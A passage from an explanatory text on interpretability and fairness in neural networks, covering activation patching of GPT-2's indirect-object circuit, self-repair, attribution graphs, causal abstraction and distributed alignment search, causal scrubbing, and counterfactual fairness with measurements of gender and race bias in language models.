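- Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that John has already appeared and pass on his position.

Further experiments checked these roles. The name movers, given a representation of a name, ranked that name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name, a different position for it, or both. The results roughly followed

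logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The heads therefore convey mainly where the repeated name stands, and only secondarily which name it is.

The full circuit, meaning the subset of the network said to produce the behaviour, has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average outputs on the altered prompts, the logit difference was still 87% of its normal size. They call this faithfulness. But a smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The faithfulness score therefore can't establish that the 26 heads are the right ones.

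They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still had similar logit differences. The logit differences stayed similar when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. The full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

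The explanation did predict that repeating Mary's name would cause errors if the model relies on repetition. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence raised the share of cases in which the model ranked John above Mary from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This result supports the general account more than the exact list of heads, since any circuit that detects repeated names would make the same error.

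Because this circuit has become a standard test case, an AI agent that "discovers" it may only be recalling the literature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and gives head numbers from published work, wrongly crediting that work to Anthropic.

### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads now copied the name to the output. This is the "or" network in a real model, except that the backup heads contributed little until the name movers were removed.

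They guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the search to individual heads and to the full range of text that the models train on. The compensation appeared in many later layers, but it was imperfect and varied from head to head.

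Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra study for the figure that the rest of a network makes up for about 70% of the effect lost when a component is removed. If so, removing a head that adds 1.0 to the correct logit lowers the final logit by only 0.3. An ablation study would still detect the head but would underestimate its direct contribution.

Apparent repair may not involve a backup. Suppose a later layer always cancels 70% of whatever the head adds to an answer's score. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 30% of what the head added, even though no other part has taken over its role. There is evidence for this kind of cancellation. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that lower the score of the model's top answer, and in GPT-2 small, two heads lower the score of the name that the name movers promote. These two heads lower it less when the name movers are removed.

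*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines this possibility by treating replacement by zero and replacement by the average as different doses of one intervention, and measuring how the total effect changes with the dose. It notes that most earlier studies looked for compensating parts only after a deletion. Measuring the suspected part both before and after the deletion helps to show whether it is a backup, which starts to promote the right answer, or a counterweight, which only stops opposing it.

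### Graphs of learned features

Attention heads and neurons are convenient units to study because they are built into the network, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Attribution graphs, which became prominent in 2025, use these features to map possible causal paths through a language model for a single prompt.

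The usual method replaces the model's MLPs with a network of features trained to reproduce their outputs. For the chosen prompt, it holds the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model and adds an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a plain sum, and an earlier feature's contribution to it is

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

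Suppose the prompt is "People in the country of the Colosseum speak". If a "Colosseum" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to an "Italy" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A program calculates every contribution like this and keeps the largest, which might leave a path from "Colosseum" through "Italy" to the output "Italian".

So far the path is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the sums describe its replacement. The same problem arose with causal proxy models, which can predict a model's outputs without sharing its organisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats finding circuits with replacement models and verifying them causally as separate topics. To check the path, an experimenter subtracts the "Italy" feature from the original model's activations and adds a "France" feature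 of similar size. If the path is right, the answer should change to "French". The experimenter can also check whether the intermediate features respond as the graph predicts, which is a stricter test because many disturbances could change the final word.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out how the model computes them. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention would show Mary's name moving to the output but not why the model outputs Mary rather than John.

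### How the set-up changes the result

The replacement value determines what the experiment removes. If a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, replacing it with 0 removes both its variation and a constant of about 10 that later layers may depend on, while replacing it with 10 removes only the variation. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with averages over sentences with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice.

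The pair of prompts determines which parts patching can detect. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, finds the parts that deal with the language. A part that makes the model answer with a place name would do the same for both landmarks, so patching it from one prompt to the other would have no effect, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

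The output metric can also hide or exaggerate an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which avoids this problem but can improve simply because a patch damages the model. For example, if the corrupted run puts the wrong answer 4 logits ahead and a patch does so much damage that the lead shrinks to 1, the metric improves by 3 although the right answer may be no more likely than before. They therefore recommend checking each answer's score separately.

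The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses learned features to study the model's mistakes on this task and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The figures probably differ because a model can prefer Mary to John and still rank some other word first.

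Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices affect the search for the indirect-object circuit. They patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, swapping names detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. When names were swapped, probability detected one of the two opposing heads and the logit difference detected both. None of these versions came close to recovering the whole circuit.

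### What a patching result licenses

A patching result shows how much a metric changed when one activation was replaced with a particular value, in a particular network and on particular prompts. Everything before that activation stayed the same, and everything after it was recomputed as usual. If patching a clean activation into the corrupted run restored the answer, that activation was sufficient in that run. If patching a corrupted activation into the clean run destroyed the answer, the original activation was necessary in that run, given whatever backups the network has. Neither result shows that the part stores the information, that no other part could play the same role, or that the effect would be the same if another part changed.

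People who use circuits often assume the last of these. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one part at a time generally can't test it. Suppose part A normally outputs a = 0, part B computes b = 2a, and there are two hypotheses about the output:

y = a + b

y = a + b + a × (b − 2a)

If an experimenter patches A to 1, B becomes 2 and both hypotheses predict 3. If the experimenter patches B to 5, A stays at 0 and both predict 5. The extra term is zero whenever only one part is patched, so the experimenter has to patch both to distinguish the hypotheses. Patching A to 1 and B to 5 gives 6 under one hypothesis and 9 under the other.

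To measure the interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues calculate

T = Y(A and B changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

where "only A changed" means that the experimenter holds B at its normal value. T is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For the "or" and "and" networks it is −1 and +1.

Kadu and colleagues applied this to the S-inhibition heads (A) and name movers (B) in GPT-2 small. In a typical run, T was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although in half of the runs the largest value was at least 17.4%. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, T was also small in all eight sentence templates. But the criteria included a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, and most of those heads' effects were too close to numerical noise for a clear answer, so they treat the finding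 as exploratory. They couldn't have obtained it from the single-head data, because a curve fitted to those data predicted T with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

The near-zero interaction also covers only part of the circuit's behavior. The experimenters fixed the name mover's output, so they tested how the model combines the two heads' outputs, but not whether the S-inhibition heads change what the name mover copies, which is their main role in Wang and colleagues' account.

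## How is a hypothesis about a network's algorithm tested?

Patching a part of a network shows that the part affects the output, but not what it computes. To test a hypothesis about what it computes, researchers use a method based on the theory of causal abstraction. They write down the algorithm they think the network follows and check whether it predicts the network's output after each patch.

### Adding three numbers

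Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that has three hidden neurons and adds three numbers perfectly. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to their sum. Suppose also that neuron 3 holds the sum of the first two numbers and neuron 1 holds the third number.

An interchange intervention on one input, called the base, gives a variable the value it takes on a second input, called the source. Here the base is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [4, 5, 6].

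1. Run the algorithm on the source. The intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its intermediate sum of 4 with the 9. The output changes from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activation of neuron 3.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite neuron 3 with the saved activation, and see whether the output is 14.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary activation patching. But because the algorithm predicts a particular number, the result can rule out many other ideas about what neuron 3 carries.

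| What neuron 3 carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The second and third numbers | 12 |
| The first and third numbers | 13 |
| The first and second numbers | 14 |
| All three numbers | 15 |

An output of 14 also counts against the idea that another neuron carries part of the intermediate sum. If neuron 2 carried half of the sum, the output would be 2 + 4.5 + 5 = 11.5.

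Any other output means some part of the hypothesis is wrong, but not necessarily the algorithm. The network may compute the intermediate sum but store it in a different neuron or across several. An output of 12 fits two rows of the table, so the experimenter would need another pair of inputs to tell them apart.

One match could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test with many bases and sources. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, neuron 3 plays the same causal role as the intermediate sum. This still doesn't show that the network has done the addition by that point, because swapping a group of neurons that held the 4 and the 5 separately would also have made the output 14.

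### The formal definition

An alignment assigns a set of the network's variables to each variable in the algorithm. The sets don't overlap, and they may leave out some of the network's variables. The alignment map τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. For example, if neuron 3 is aligned with the sum of the first two numbers, and its activation is always three times that sum, then τ(12) = 4 and τ(27) = 9.

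Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and L_i the network after intervention i. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart τ(i) in the algorithm. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

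In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues construct the map for intermediate variables by running the network and the algorithm on each input and pairing the network's activation with the algorithm's value. This fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different values. For example, if neuron 3 held only the first number, its activation would be the same for [1, 3, 5] and [1, 4, 5], although the intermediate sums are 4 and 5. The map also doesn't cover activations that no input produces, so the algorithm yields no predictions about them.

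*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) describes a medical case in which a high-level variable fails. Experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol both raises and lowers the risk of heart disease. The total combines two types of cholesterol with different effects, so the effect of raising it depends on which type increases. An equation that uses only the total therefore cannot correctly predict the effects of both types.

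Researchers can check every swap only if the task is very small. One such task is hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. If each object can have one of three shapes, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 for swapping both variables from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm and provide code confirming that the network and the algorithm always agree.

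For trained networks, researchers usually report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For one variable and n inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ over all b and s of [ τ(L_s(b)) = H_s(τ(b)) ]

Here L_s(b) and H_s(τ(b)) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm for base b after a swap from source s, and the square bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the formula gives the ordinary rate of agreement between network and algorithm. A network can therefore score 100% on its task and much less on this measure.

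### When a variable is spread over several neurons

The test so far assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

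h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. Each neuron contains a mixture of both inputs, because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees.

The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the network keeps x₁ and x₂ as separate variables, swapping in the source's x₁ should change the answer to "true".

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
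| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with x₁ from the source, after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping the first neuron gives the wrong answer because part of x₁ is in the second neuron. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees produces two new coordinates, the first equal to x₁ and the second to x₂. If the experimenter swaps the first coordinate, rotates the result forwards, and lets the network continue, it gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

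In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates to give each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Rotate the layer's activations for the base and the source.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

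The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. With R for the rotation and h(b) and h(s) for the activations on the base and the source, steps 2 to 4 give the layer the new activation

h* = R⁻¹( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s) )

where P₁ keeps only the coordinates for the swapped variable and P₀ keeps all the others. A rotation is convenient because it loses no information and is easy to reverse. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that allows any learnable function with an inverse.

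### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and their co-authors trained small networks on hierarchical equality until the networks made no mistakes, then tested three hypotheses about what the first hidden layer represents. They compared the learned rotations with a brute-force search over groups of neurons and with the alignment to groups of neurons that was closest to the learned one. Guessing would score about 0.50.

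| What the network represents | Learned rotation | Brute-force search | Closest alignment with whole neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher who had looked only at whole neurons would probably have rejected the correct algorithm. The second hypothesis is compatible with the first, since a network that checks both pairs also checks the left one. The third hypothesis, which does compete with the first, did no better than guessing.

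The learned scores are the best of three runs, and the researchers measured them on the same swaps they used to train the rotation. A powerful enough search might score well even on a network that lacks the hypothesized structure, so Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. The search failed on small networks, but its score rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. The equality networks had only 16 or 32 hidden neurons per layer, so the search's power alone is unlikely to explain their perfect score.

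The second experiment tested BERT on deciding whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half of the examples contained a negation that reversed the answer. The hypothesis was that BERT represents both whether the first word implies the second and whether there is a negation. In layer 9, the learned rotation again scored 1.00.

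The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the coordinates that seemed to represent the relation between the words. It isolated the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so BERT was storing the two words side by side at this point, like the neurons that hold 4 and 5 without adding them. Swapping the whole group still worked because both words moved together. When the researchers tried to split the equality networks' "left pair matches" coordinates in the same way, the score was only 0.51, which is much better evidence that those networks had already made the comparison.

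### Price comparison in a language model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say yes only if an item's price was between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. The paper's version of the search also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, because trying every number by hand would take too long in a layer with 4,096 coordinates.

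They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. Suppose the base has limits of $3 and $8 and a price of $2, so the answer is no. The source has limits of $4 and $9 and a price of $5. If Alpaca represents whether the price is above the lower limit, swapping in that fact from the source should change the answer to yes, because $2 is below the base's upper limit of $8. If Alpaca instead represents the pair of limits, swapping in the source's pair should leave the answer at no, because $2 is not between $4 and $9.

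| What Alpaca represents | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The random rotations estimate how well a meaningless alignment would score. They score higher on the last two hypotheses because swaps under those hypotheses change the correct answer less often, so a swap that has no effect is right more often. The gap between 0.72 and 0.90 therefore understates the difference between the hypotheses.

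Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network with the same design but random weights. The highest accuracy was 0.69, which is close to the 0.66 that always giving the most common answer would score, and about as high as the two weaker hypotheses scored on Alpaca. An accuracy of around 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the hypothesized algorithm.

The best evidence comes from reusing a rotation on new prompts. The researchers learned a rotation with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, where it scored 0.94, then applied it unchanged with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, where it scored 0.95. Rotations for the two-limit hypothesis scored 0.83 both when the prompt began with irrelevant text and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The random network's alignment scored 0 on all these checks. These results make it unlikely that the search simply found a direction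 that pushes Alpaca towards "yes".

The researchers conclude that Alpaca solves the task by checking the limits. The results clearly favour this over the two alternatives they tested, but there may be others that nobody has thought of. Even a perfect score would show only that the algorithm is one correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper, examines whether several alignments can pass equally well. A low score doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent, because the search can get stuck or miss variables that no rotation separates.

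### What approximate agreement means

A score of 100% was hardly possible, because Alpaca was wrong 15% of the time and the algorithms never make mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that also predicted Alpaca's mistakes could reach 100%. They tested the two-limit hypothesis on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and it still scored 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca was making the same checks and narrowly missing the right answer.

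A score below 100% can also leave unclear which inputs produce the disagreements. Suppose an adding network matches the hypothesised algorithm in every test except those where the third number is 7, which make up a tenth of the tests. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as for a network that departs from the algorithm at random a tenth of the time. But the algorithm predicts the first network perfectly whenever the third number is not 7.

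Geiger and colleagues' general definition in *Causal Abstraction* leaves the researcher to choose how to measure the difference between two results, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the differences. An output of 13.9 instead of 14 is a failure if the outputs have to match exactly, but only a small error if the measure is the distance between them. The summary can be the average or the worst case, and someone who relies on an explanation for safety may need the worst case.

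### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes all the changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

For the adding network on [1, 3, 5], the procedure would be:

1. Replace neuron 3's activation with its activation on a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 4, such as [2, 2, 8].
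2. Replace neuron 1's activation with its activation on a random input whose third number is also 5, such as [7, 1, 5].
3. Replace neuron 2's activation with its activation on any input, because the hypothesis gives it no role.
4. Compute the output, which should still be 9.

In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and applies the same rule to everything that feeds into each part, so it tests the whole hypothesis at once. If the hypothesis omits an important connection, scrubbing will usually destroy the information that connection carries.

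Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier in a passage, the model is more likely to predict "B" after a later "A". A simple hypothesis about which attention heads pass on which information recovered 35% of the performance. Adding some missing routes to the hypothesis, such as letting the model match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the figure to 86%.

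These percentages are hard to compare between hypotheses with different levels of detail. In a network that checks whether brackets balance, two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84%, while a fuller hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, which gives it more chances to fail. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no replacements, so it recovers 100%.

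For the same reason, scrubbing can't test a claim about a property that no other input in the dataset shares. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions. There is probably only one such text in the data, so the only permitted replacement is the activation already there, and performance stays the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. Researchers can solve this problem if they can write new texts with the same property.

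Scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can accept false claims about parts of the network that don't affect the output. If neuron 2 is such a part, a hypothesis that it holds the third number's square will pass, because replacing its activation doesn't change the output. An interchange intervention would expose the error if the square affected the algorithm's output. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

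### Building the explanation in

Researchers who are free to train a new network can make it follow a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose. The adding network would learn from ordinary examples, such as [1, 3, 5] with the answer 9, and also from swaps. After receiving neuron 3's activation from [4, 5, 6], it would have to output 14. Training minimises

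error on ordinary examples + error after swaps

Distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation while the network stays fixed, but here the researcher decides in advance where each variable should be and adjusts the network's weights to fit.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. It states that if the error after swaps reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. That guarantee requires zero error on every possible swap, but training covers only a sample, so researchers still have to test the network on swaps left out of training. The results can also depend on which parts of the network are chosen to represent which variables.

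The extra training need not make the network worse at its task. Stanford AI Lab reports that adding swaps to distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a larger one, improved the small model on several standard tests. The larger model took the place of the algorithm there. But as with causal proxy models, the resulting explanation describes only the new network.

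## What can causal explanations show about discrimination?

When people suspect that a model discriminates against women, they want to know whether its decisions would be different if the applicants were men. The question is ambiguous because sex can affect a decision in several ways. Suppose an employer's model computes

score = 5 × years of experience − 2 if the applicant is a woman

and that being a woman lowers a person's average experience from 8 years to 6. The average man scores 40 and the average woman 28, so the total effect of being a woman is −12. Of this, −2 is a direct effect of the penalty in the formula, and −10 is an indirect effect that runs through experience. If the employer deletes the penalty, women still score 10 points less on average.

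### The same decision in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, such as sex, X is the person's other features, and U is the background factors. Ŷ_A←a′(U) is the prediction she would have received if her attribute had been a′ and her background factors had stayed the same.

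Dina has 7 years of experience, one more than the average woman, and scores 35 − 2 = 33. If she were a man with the same background factors, she would have 9 years, one more than the average man, and would score 45. The model is therefore unfair to her by 12 points. The employer could make it counterfactually fair by replacing the penalty with a 10-point bonus for women, so that Dina would score 45 as a woman or as a man.

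The fair formula uses sex as an input, and a formula that ignores sex is unfair. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who have no more accidents than anyone else. A linear formula that uses only colour overcharges that group, and adding race as an input removes the overcharge.

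They also predicted first-year grades for law students, using a survey of 21,790 people. Their fair model estimated how much race and sex had shifted each student's earlier grades and exam score, and based its prediction on what remained. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything. The true loss of accuracy may be smaller, because the researchers measured error against actual first-year grades, which they believe race and sex also bias. The results also depend on the causal model they assumed, and data alone can't show that such a model is right, as in the earlier example of age and glasses.

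The adjusted formula gives men and women the same average score, so it is unclear whether the causal definition adds anything. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that it adds very little to demographic parity, which requires a model to give every group the same distribution of predictions. Rosenblatt argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair.

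But the two definitions differ. If the employer gave each woman the score of a randomly chosen man, the groups would have the same distribution of scores, but Dina's score would usually differ from the 45 she would have earned as a man. Kusner and colleagues had also shown that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies parity if people's recorded features determine the background factors it uses, as they do in Dina's case, but may not otherwise.

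### Which paths are unfair?

The employer may reply that experience matters for the job and that a bonus of 10 points is unfair to men. Kusner and colleagues allow for this view with a path-specific definition, which holds some features at their actual values:

P(Ŷ_A←a, F←f(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′, F←f(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

F is the set of features whose use counts as acceptable, and f is this person's values for those features. If experience is in F, we compare Dina's 33 with the 35 she would score as a man with 7 years of experience. Deleting the penalty is then enough to make the model fair.

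Causal analysis can separate the −2 from the −10, but it can't determine whether the employer has to correct for the −10. That is a moral and legal question, and the answer may depend on why women have less experience. Someone who thinks it's because employers refused to hire them will probably answer differently from someone who thinks women prefer other careers.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard real example. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but this gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Kusner and colleagues judge the overall gap acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department, arguing that free will outweighs any cultural influences on that choice. A critic who thinks schools steer girls away from mathematics could reject this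 judgment without disputing the figures. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) accepts that the main disputes are about society, not technology, but says this is no excuse for ignoring the causal effects of belonging to a disadvantaged group.

### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

A more fundamental objection is that sex and race are not separate causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make this objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* by challenging modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that can change without affecting the others. Under this assumption, an arrow from sex to work experience implies that sex exists apart from women's typical careers and that its other effects would stay the same if those careers changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think many of these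 supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and "believes in the resurrection". The graph implies that if all Catholics started attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is partly what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but claim that removing such practices from the category would make it a different category.

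They then argue that this matters morally. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and perhaps unkind. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because people's sex affects how society treats them in many other ways. On this view, the so-called indirect effects make the direct effect discriminatory, so an analysis that removes them removes the reason for concern. We may learn little about whether Berkeley discriminated against women from knowing how it would have treated them if equal numbers of men and women had applied to study mathematics.

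Kusner and colleagues had already answered an older form of the objection, which denies that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's sex" as shorthand for many specific changes that might be possible individually, even if nobody could make them all at once. They also point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications. These change the race an employer perceives, so they can measure its effect without changing the applicant's actual race.

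The objection seems much stronger against the −10 than against the −2. A trained model's formula stays the same until someone changes it, so anyone can replace "woman" with "man" in the input and see the score rise by 2, whatever sex ultimately is. The −10 depends on what career Dina would have had as a man, and it is unclear which facts about her life should stay the same in that comparison. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone using the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. The moral half of the objection still applies to the −2. It is easy to measure, but that doesn't make it the only part of the −12 that counts as discrimination.

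### Gender stereotypes in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues looked for gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a model from 2019. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. They repeated this for 2,873 prompts, combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average effect ranged from 97 to 225 across five versions of GPT-2, compared with 0.12 for a network with random weights.

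These numbers don't measure bias alone. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first prompt, but it should still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". If its second ratio were also 13.1, its total effect would be about 12. The original ratio of 0.14 is better evidence of a stereotype.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. The researchers gave each model the text "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming", which fits the farmer, and "was caring", which fits the nurse. They then changed "she" to "he", which should make little difference to a model without gender stereotypes. The ratio of the two probabilities rose by an average of 25% in GPT-2 small and 105% in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. The effect mostly grew with model size, and Vig and colleagues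 suggest that larger models reproduce more of the bias in their training text.

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that pass on this effect. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. This result may exaggerate how concentrated the bias is, because many of the other heads reduced the effect and so lowered the total that the 10 heads matched.

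### Do newer models ignore race and sex?

Toker and colleagues report that proprietary language models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because developers train them to. They tested this on LIBERTy, the benchmark of texts generated from known equations. For each concept change, they sum the absolute changes in the model's probabilities across all labels. The table compares GPT-4o's average reactions to concept changes in job applicants' statements with the effects of those changes on the applicants' quality under the equations.

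| Concept | Effect in the equations | GPT-4o's reaction | Reaction as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.636 | 0.417 | 66% |
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.208 | 56% |
| Age | 0.913 | 0.355 | 39% |
| Education | 1.357 | 0.679 | 50% |
| Work experience | 0.866 | 0.727 | 84% |
| Volunteering | 0.586 | 0.251 | 43% |
| Certificates | 0.599 | 0.227 | 38% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.209 | 0.237 | 113% |

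GPT-4o did react less to race, gender and age than the equations would justify, but it also reacted less to education, volunteering and certificates. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had not been trained on data from these invented equations, while three of the other models had. Llama-3.1, an open model that also had no such training, reacted weakly to every concept. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the study. When it predicted violence against nurses, its reaction to race was 0.724, higher than any other model's and above the true effect of 0.484.

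These scores also can't separate discrimination from legitimate reactions. In the equations for job applicants, race and gender affect quality only through education and its consequences. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change her education, which can change the prediction of a model that ignores gender. The scores are total effects, like the −12, but an employer accused of penalising women directly would want to know the direct effect, like the −2.

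### Small reactions can grow in use

Tests that change only the applicant's name come closer to measuring the direct effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in names signalling race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. With simple prompts that included a warning against bias, the models showed little difference between groups.

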